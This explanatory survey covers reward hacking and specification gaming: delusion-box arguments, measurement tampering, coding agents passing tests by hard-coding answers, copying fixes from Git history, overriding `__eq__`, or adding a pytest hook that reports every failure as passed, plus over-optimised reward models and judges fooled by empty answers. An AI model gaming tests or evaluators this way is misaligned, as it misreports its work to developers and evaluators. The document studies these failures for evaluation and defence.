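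Ring and Orseau consider a box that lets an agent alter what it receives from its environment. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent, whose reward is part of that input, will program the box to show the highest possible reward at every step, whatever happens outside. Giving the agent a different objective does not necessarily stop it from using the box. A goal-seeking agent will use it if it recognises the goal by its observations, because it can fake them, and an agent rewarded for predicting its observations can make them trivially predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they studied, the only exception was the knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world and cannot rule any out with observations it has written itself.

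A deluded agent may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable assumptions, a reinforcement learning agent whose code the world can change behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once the delusion box guarantees the maximum reward, the remaining threat is damage to the agent itself.

The argument depends on an agent that knows about the box and can work out what the box would do. The NetHack and Minecraft agents had no such knowledge and found their exploits by trial and error. The thought experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often real systems will deceive their own sensors. It does show that better planning is no protection, since the ideal planner goes straight to the box. Everitt and colleagues later gave a separate formal treatment of tampering with a reward function's inputs.

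### Detecting a false reading

Repeating a measurement helps only if the second measurement can fail in different ways from the first. *CUDA-L1* ran each program for up to 30 minutes, took the median of seven averages, and repeated any suspiciously large speedup on another GPU of the same type. Such precautions matter because a search tends to select programs with lucky errors. If 1,000 equally good programs each get one reading with normally distributed noise, the best reading will on average be more than three standard deviations too high. Repetition removes that error but not the one caused by hidden streams, because a second GPU with the same timer would give the same false time.

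Layzell's oscilloscope was a better check because it displayed the signal itself, while the converter gave only a frequency. But in some of his earlier experiments, the oscilloscope had become part of the solution. The evolved circuits used it as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it.

For kernels, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses a measurement that is harder for the program to manipulate. It installs each kernel in the software that serves a complete language model, and a separate process times how long users would wait for the model's first token (a word or piece of a word) and for each one after it. These times include all the work, whichever stream or process does it, and the kernel cannot rewrite a clock in another process. People who deploy the model also care about these waiting times, so a kernel that does well on them is much less likely to be fast only in the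 benchmark.

Waiting for later consequences can expose a false reading without a second instrument. A phantom crafting table looks real until the agent tries to use it. Dharna and colleagues report that the problem did not occur when OpenAI started from a model further trained on videos of the early game, even though the reward function still had the flaw. That agent already knew how to make real tools, and taking the shortcut would have meant losing the larger rewards for items that need them. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its games. This works only if the score includes the later steps and the agent is good enough to reach them. The NetHack task ended as soon as the Oracle's symbol appeared, so the agent never had to do anything with the Oracle.

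The problem is harder when a system can falsify every measurement at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studied this case with four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome occurred or tampering only made it seem so. The detector starts from a language model that predicts the measurements accurately, in the hope that the model represents the two situations differently even though it makes the same prediction for both. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell well short of perfect detection.

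Those examples were ready-made texts, and no system had learned to tamper to score well. The paper recommended training a policy next, so that researchers could measure success more directly. Work on kernels has since produced many cases of real tampering, although the engineers were trying to get faster code. Their detectors are also more practical. *SOL-ExecBench* combines runtime checks with a language model that reads the code, and it rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total, for exploits of all kinds. Reading the code is possible because a kernel is a short text that must contain any exploit it uses. A policy like the NetHack agent's is a large array of numbers, and the researchers discovered what it was doing by watching it play.

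## How do models exploit tests and scoring programs?

For programming tasks, the evaluator is usually a program. A language model works as an agent that can run commands and edit files over many turns. It works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that holds the instructions and often a whole software project. When the agent submits its work, a test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) traces this format to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and notes that training environments now use it too.

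The score is often just pass or fail. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on CodeWorld, an environment where the agent adds features to existing software. An attempt earns 1 if the new feature passes all its tests and the old features still pass theirs, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. This is the middle value once the list is in order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The agent can see these tests:

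```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
    assert median([7]) == 7
```

A correct solution sorts the list first:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    mid = len(xs) // 2
    if len(xs) % 2 == 1:
        return xs[mid]
    return (xs[mid - 1] + xs[mid]) / 2
```

An agent can pass the tests without working out a solution if it satisfies only the visible checks, finds an existing answer, or alters the tests.

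### Satisfying only the visible checks

The crudest method is to hard-code the expected answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (4, 1, 3, 2): 2.5, (7,): 7}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

This function passes all three checks and returns 0 for every other list. A function that returns the mean would also pass, because the mean equals the median in each of the three lists, and a careless programmer could easily write that function in good faith. Both functions would fail a further check that `median([1, 2, 9]) == 2`, since the first returns 0 and the second returns 4.

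Automated systems exploited weak tests long before language models did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing programs, was given a sorting program to fix. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's version passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Models also write hollow code, which has the outline of a solution but skips the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training whose program kept running out of time. The model worked out that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, so it planned to return success immediately whenever the input was empty.

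In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that annotators had screened for unfair tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that would not have fixed the problem in real use. In one task, an assertion (a check that stops the program if something is wrong) failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but CAISI found that o4-mini had disabled the assertion instead.

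CAISI found more cases on CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. The scoring program checks only for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would put the server into an infinite loop, but instead it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the exploits were due at least as much to the tasks as to the models.

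A model that can read the whole scoring program can see what the program checks. METR found in 2025 that o3 exploited tasks in the RE-Bench suite more than 43 times as often as tasks in the HCAST suite. One possible reason is that o3 could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

### Leakage

Leakage means getting the answer from material that the designers meant to hide or that was not part of the task. It can happen even when the tests are sound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. Of these, 31.08 percent passed weak tests and 32.67 percent involved a leaked solution. The audit covered only one combination of agent and model, so these figures can't be applied to others.

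Programmers usually keep a project in Git, which stores each saved version as a commit. To turn an old bug into a task, benchmark designers reset the project's files to the commit just before the fix, but the fix itself may remain in the stored history. If the median task came from such a project, the agent would need only two commands:

```
git log --all --oneline -- stats.py
git show 8c1f2ab:stats.py > stats.py
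```

The first lists every commit that changed the file, including later ones. The second replaces the file with the version from the commit that fixed it. The function is now correct and would pass any further test of the median.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) shows an agent doing this with a security flaw in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The researchers deliberately left the project's full history in the sandbox. Their normal setup replaces it with a single commit. Before editing anything, the agent searched the log for the bug report's number and read the original fix. Its patch then passed the developers' own test and blocked a demonstration of the attack.

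This differs from training-data contamination, in which a model has memorised answers from its training text. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that a model can exploit a leak in the sandbox even if it has never seen the solution before. The public sandboxes for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, could retain future commits in this way. In an audit, the software company Cursor judged that one model had retrieved most of its successful fixes there.

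#### The leaks in Maco-RL

Leaks do more damage in training, which reinforces whatever earned the reward. Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of leak. On a task from Django, a widely used web framework, the model ran `git show` to retrieve the fix and changed the target function to match. In CodeWorld, it copied the missing feature from `build/lib`, a folder left over from an earlier build. On FeatureBench, a related benchmark, it recovered the code from a second copy of the source directory and repaired the import errors this caused.

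In one early training run, the model used exposed reference code in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts, but in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. This matters because training reinforces each attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of seven other attempts at the same task. If one attempt copies the answer and earns 1 while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0, the copy's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1 and each honest attempt's is 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. Training therefore makes copying more likely and honest attempts less likely.

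The tasks were hard enough for this to happen often. In a screening of the CodeWorld tasks, about 83 percent were never solved in eight attempts. The paper's sampling rule also favours tasks that the model has recently solved about a quarter of the time. If the early run used that rule, tasks whose answers the model had occasionally copied would have come up more often than tasks it always failed.

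Zhang and colleagues closed the leaks by deleting the Git history that contained fixes, the build files, the installed copies of the target projects and the duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, since closing the leaks would not have stopped models from altering the tests.

#### Answers on the web and in the scorer

Many benchmarks and their solutions are public. On Cybench, which uses past challenges from hacking competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three challenges, and o3 one, by looking up other people's solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 used it twice to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. According to CAISI's *Background*, models' performance fell by about 15 percent when another evaluator, Scale AI,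 blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

A more elaborate case involved BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark and recovered its answers on two of the questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model began with ordinary searches, which in one case took about 30 million tokens. After hundreds of failures, it inferred from the oddly specific wording that the question might come from a test. It went through known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and then identified BrowseComp.

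BrowseComp's designers had encrypted the answers with XOR, which combines each byte of text with a byte of a key. Applying the same key again restores the text, and the key was in the benchmark's public code. The model wrote a decryption program, but its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format. It found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. For one question it confirmed the decrypted answer with a normal search, and for the other it submitted the answer directly.

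The same strategy failed on sixteen other questions, mostly because of file formats or login barriers. In four cases, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a safety problem because nobody had restricted the model's searches. That is a fair view of the model's behaviour, but the two answers are still not evidence of how well it does the kind of search that BrowseComp was built to measure.

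An agent may also get answers from the scoring system. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, revealed one task's hidden tests using exploits it hid in its intermediate submissions. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The UK's AISI lists probing the evaluation software for leaked solutions as a common kind of cheating in its cybersecurity tests.

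### Altering the tests

An agent whose median function always returns 0 could change the first test to `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 0`. Many benchmarks keep such edits from affecting the score by restoring the original test files before scoring. CAISI saw five models edit tests on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often, but the scoring system undid the edits, so none of the models gained anything.

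Restoring the files is not always enough. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that on SWE-bench, a submission can add a file that changes how the test program reports its results. For the median task, the file might look like this:

```python
# conftest.py
import pytest

@pytest.hookimpl(hookwrapper=True)
def pytest_runtest_makereport(item, call):
    result = yield
    result.get_result().outcome = "passed"
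```

The test program, pytest, automatically loads any file with this name. Pytest still runs the original tests and they still fail, but this code changes each failure to "passed" before pytest reports it. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 replaced the evaluator for a programming-contest task with a function that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program for every problem.

Other exploits leave the test code alone but take control of the comparison:

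```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return Anything()
```

Python evaluates `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` by calling the `__eq__` method of the object that `median` returns, so a model can pass this test by returning an object whose `__eq__` method always returns `True`. METR caught o3 using the same trick with an array of numbers on a GPU task. Strictly, this exploits the evaluator without tampering with it, since the test runs exactly as written. *Who Grades the Agent?* nevertheless groups it with tampering, which is understandable because the comparison no longer checks anything.

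Some tests compute the correct answer from data that the submitted code can change. For example, a test might check `median(xs) == correct_median(xs)`. If the submitted function replaces the contents of the list with a single zero and then returns 0, the correct function receives the altered list and also returns 0, so the test passes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* includes this exploit among the 26 kinds in its collection of about 750 coding problems.

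Editing a test can be a legitimate part of a coding task. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, notes that agents often add tests or update expected outputs when they change what a program does. In the clearest cases of cheating, the agent removes checks, makes a test accept more outputs or hides a feature it has broken. If a new expected value is as strict as the old one but matches the agent's own wrong solution, the agent may have misunderstood the task. About five of the paper's judgements were near the line between cheating and misunderstanding.

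### Counting exploits

Gabor and colleagues built the EvilGenie benchmark from 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes to work on a problem in a folder that contained the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that ran them. The agent could read or edit everything in the folder. The researchers withheld 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

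To find exploits, the researchers flagged any submission that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test, and any that changed the test files. They also had language models judge each solution from its code and the problem statement. A person then reviewed the flagged submissions.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Some of these were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so the researchers reported them separately.

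| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution does some real work but not enough to solve the problem. For example, it might search small inputs exhaustively and return 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Including them would raise Claude Code's reward hacking rate on clear problems from about 2 percent to almost 23 percent, so the definition affects the result more than the choice of agent does.

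Held-out tests did not always distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the test cases were too alike. In the median example, the function that returns the mean would still pass if the hidden tests only added more lists with equal means and medians. Hidden tests also rejected some legitimate solutions because they were too slow or missed one unusual case. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examines only successful submissions will miss them.

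Checking for edited files is simple, but a model may edit a file for an innocent reason. On 3.4 percent of the clear problems, Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests, probably because it had learned to clean up its own temporary files. In one other case, it removed the time limit from the script, but its solution was correct anyway.

The model judges did best. On clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known exploit. But the full set of submissions used to compare the judges contained only 12 confirmed exploits, and people did not systematically review the unflagged submissions. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite worse results for judges on SWE-bench, where an exploit may be a few lines in a large project.

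CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of three models that rated each transcript against a list of known tricks. Transcripts can reveal a web search that leaves no trace in the final code. People then checked the apparent successes. CAISI reports that models cheated successfully in at least 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the lower bounds were 0.1 percent for leakage and 0.2 percent for exploits of the tests. Failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess was right.

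#### Planting the exploit

Researchers don't need judges if they know exactly where the exploit is. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called `admin/` to the sandbox for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The folder contained the reference solution and the hidden tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software in the sandbox logged every time the agent read or changed one of these files.

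They ran five models on each task under five conditions. The first used the original instructions. The others added a general warning about a vulnerability, a warning about an information leak, an instruction not to access solutions or tests, and an instruction not to read `admin/`. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak warning | No solutions or tests | Don't read `admin/` |
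|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since designers can tell an agent not to cheat but cannot name a flaw they haven't found. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, and in one run it concluded that using the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2 found a loophole in the strictest instruction by reasoning that it could run the files in `admin/` as long as it did not read them.

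The log is reliable evidence that an agent opened a file, but not that this changed the answer. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, when an agent is often still looking around. The README in the folder explained that the files were for validating the benchmark but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Calling that reward hacking seems harsh, even though the score is no longer valid.

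The log also omits every exploit that does not involve the planted files. A separate dataset, Terminal Wrench, documents other exploits in Terminal Bench, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. They also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. Each exploited at least 78 percent of tasks on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's exploit rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on the others.

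Researchers can also measure how much exploits raise a model's score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares the share of tasks an agent solves in the original SWE-Bench Pro sandboxes with the share it solves in the same sandboxes without the future history. EleutherAI scores each solution with both a flawed checker and a secure one and uses the difference to measure hacking. That difference also includes honest but buggy code that the flawed checker accepts, which accounted for many of the apparent exploits in EleutherAI's training runs.

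How evaluators score exploits can matter more than how they find them. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

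### Is leakage a separate kind of exploit?

An agent that alters a test replaces G, the evaluator in the scoring chain, with a more lenient one. An agent that hard-codes answers leaves G unchanged and exploits the inputs that G doesn't cover. When an agent copies the fix for bluemonday, however, G works correctly. The patched code behaves as the tests indicate, and no additional test would reveal a problem.

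Leakage belongs in the same class as altered tests because it exploits an assumption built into the evaluator. The designers wanted to know whether the agent could repair the bug from a description, so a perfect referee who saw the whole attempt would not give credit for copying the repair. The scoring program does, because it checks only the finished code, on the assumption that correct code is evidence of the skill under test.

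There are still practical reasons to make it a subclass. Leaked answers and weak tests need different fixes, such as deleting the Git history for the first and writing better tests for the second. A copied fix also usually works for people who use the code, unlike a hard-coded one. NIST separates "solution contamination" from "grader gaming", and *Who Grades the Agent?* lists disclosure of evaluation information separately from tampering with the checks.

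The main objection to these subclasses is that agents combine the mechanisms. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents read the hidden tests in 339 runs and the reference solution in 222, and did both in many runs. An agent that has read the hidden tests can hard-code their answers, which makes the case both leakage and an exploit of incomplete checks. The subclass label then records how the agent got its information, and the reader has to check the finished code to see how the agent used it.

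Whether something counts as leakage also depends on what the task allowed. *FrogNano* treats reading old commits to find out when a bug appeared as ordinary debugging, even if the old code looks much like the solution. Its reviewers call something a leak only with evidence that the material dates from after the task's starting point, concerns the same bug and influenced the submission. Outside a test, someone whose software has a bug that another programmer has already fixed would usually want the agent to find the fix.

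## How are learned reward models and AI judges exploited?

Developers use learned judges to grade qualities that a test suite cannot check, such as whether a summary is clear or a story is moving. A learned judge is either a reward model trained for the purpose or a general language model instructed to grade. It will score any text, including text unlike anything it was trained on, and nobody can list in advance the texts it will score incorrectly.

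### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. It learns from people's recorded choices between pairs of responses, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into the probability that a person picks y over y′:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

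A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues explain that the language model then usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, λ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage.

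D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y that π writes.

If the trained model's responses are all 55 times as probable as they were under the starting model, the divergence is log 55, or about 4. (Logarithms here are natural, and the unit is the nat.)

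Developers penalise this movement because a reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If the longer answer is better in every pair, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the data don't show when an answer becomes too long. The language model can then raise its score by writing answers longer than any in the comparisons, even when the extra text adds nothing. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had seen this happen in other experiments.

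### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true goal gets worse. Researchers had often seen it in language models but had not measured it carefully, because that would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the true reward, which in this set-up was the gold model's score.

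They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. In both formulas, the α term describes the early gains and the β term describes the later losses.

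Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The slope of the true reward R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals 1. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches d² = 4 at n ≈ 147.

| Responses sampled, n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

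Someone who saw only the proxy's scores would choose 22,000 samples because those scores keep rising, though most of the benefit comes from the first 16. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so true reward fell off more slowly. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where true reward peaked, although the researchers tried only those two sizes. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, but they thought this result might depend on their settings.

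Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then the true reward would rise on average by half as much as the proxy and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

Their gold model is itself a learned judge, so the curves don't reflect errors made by the people who label real data. They also don't reflect deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to attempt.

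#### What newer work has found

Some newer methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true reward. A curve quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

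Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The √K part comes from a familiar fact about picking the best of several random draws. If responses have normally distributed worth with standard deviation σ, the best of n is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and log n is roughly the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. The log M part arises because, in their simplified model, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, so a policy can't do better than pick the best of those.

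Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96 percent when a third of the labels were flipped at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding data helps only modestly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent. Ten times as much data also raises the useful limit on K by only about 2.3 nats, so developers who collect more comparisons should loosen the limit only slightly. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training one, and the formula has not yet been tested on human preferences.

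### Weddings and goblins

The most famous over-optimised model is known only from an anecdote. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told it to the writer Janus, who published it in the 2022 essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Christiano's team had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The team tried only openings from a fiction dataset, and every story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

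Dharna and colleagues suggest that the human labellers had consistently rated wedding stories as very positive. They also quote Christiano's explanation that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If it gave a wedding 0.99 and a birthday 0.95, for example, ending any story with a wedding would earn a higher reward. The section break occurred because the reward measured only how positive the text was and did not penalise abandoning the original story. Even a perfectly accurate sentiment model would have given the new story a high score, so this part of the case results from a flawed objective.

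*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a summariser that OpenAI over-optimised against a reward model of human preferences. The summariser wrote every summary to the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". Human labellers are unlikely to have preferred these misspellings, so they probably reflect errors in the reward model.

A milder case reached ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses after GPT-5.1 launched. The company later traced the increase to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

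The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language but not for goblins, so OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these creatures higher. Rogero calls this reward a reward model, but OpenAI says only "reward signal", so it may have been another kind of judge.

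The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the example responses it had used to train GPT-5.5. Some of OpenAI's training examples were earlier models' outputs, so a later model could learn a habit that had been rewarded in an earlier one. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

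OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward dealt with the source of the habit, and filtering the data stopped the habit from passing from one generation of models to the next. GPT-5.5 had started training before both changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins. The instruction suppresses the word without changing what the model learned. OpenAI has not published figures for a model trained entirely after the changes.

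### Searches that fooled their own judges

A system can exploit a judge even if no model is being trained. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that searches for hard and varied programming puzzles. One language model writes puzzles for a requested combination of skills, and another chooses from a list of 20 the skills each puzzle needs. ACES files the puzzle under the chosen skills and later shows it to the first model as an example.

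In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, and the labeller labelled them according to those descriptions. A trivial puzzle could therefore be filed under a rare combination of skills, where it had few competitors and the program often chose it as an example. The generator then imitated both the puzzle and its misleading description. Selecting these examples reinforced this behaviour as a training update would, although the models' parameters never changed.

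Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by having a model write the description afterwards, from the puzzle and its solution, with no mention of the requested skills. Dharna and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the false claims were in code comments and the labeller saw only the code after the fix. The fix worked because the labeller no longer saw the generator's claims about a puzzle, so to get a puzzle labelled as recursion, the generator had to write code that at least looked recursive. Pourcel and colleagues say this reduces the problem, but warn that any score based on AI feedback remains open to exploitation. They also measured variety with separate models that the search had not optimised against.

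*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes a search for varied prompts that cause a chatbot to give unsafe responses, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. An early version scored each prompt by the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the chatbot's response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search drifted toward text so strange that it confused both the chatbot and the classifier. Although the classifier had the right evidence, it began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the collection of prompts filled up with attacks that did not work.

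The researchers replaced the score with a comparison, in which a language model chose the more harmful of two responses, one to a new prompt and one to the prompt already in the collection. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce any bias toward either position. In a test on Llama 2-chat 7B, the score-based version had a higher success rate than the comparison version according to Llama Guard, the classifier it was optimising, but a lower one according to GPT-4.

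Comparing responses directly probably helped because the classifier's score cannot exceed 1. Once a false alarm scores near 1, even a truly dangerous response can hardly displace it, and the paper found that the score-based search soon almost stopped updating its collection. In a direct comparison, the dangerous response can still win. But the new version also used a different model as its judge, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

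Llama Guard had agreed with human annotators almost as often as they agreed with one another (78 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent) on 100 prompts sampled from the project's collections. But the project used the comparison-based search by default, so most or all of those prompts probably came from searches that were not designed to raise Llama Guard's score. Agreement with people on such a sample is weak evidence of how well a judge will perform against a search designed to raise its score.

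### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use general language models to mark answers right or wrong, and some of these judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten "master keys", minimal responses such as a single punctuation mark. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer up to 35 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were vulnerable too. The paper's own judges, trained to resist such responses, accepted almost none of the ten, though this is weaker evidence about untested strings.

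Newer judges can still be easy to fool. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) ran the same kind of test on two recent open models. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace, "{", as an answer to 84.7 percent of problems. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted the brace, and the answer that fooled it most often, "Thought process:", worked on 1.5 percent of problems.

A weakness like this affects training only if the model being trained stumbles on it. The expected number of false rewards in a training step is

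number of responses × share that use the string × share of those that the judge accepts.

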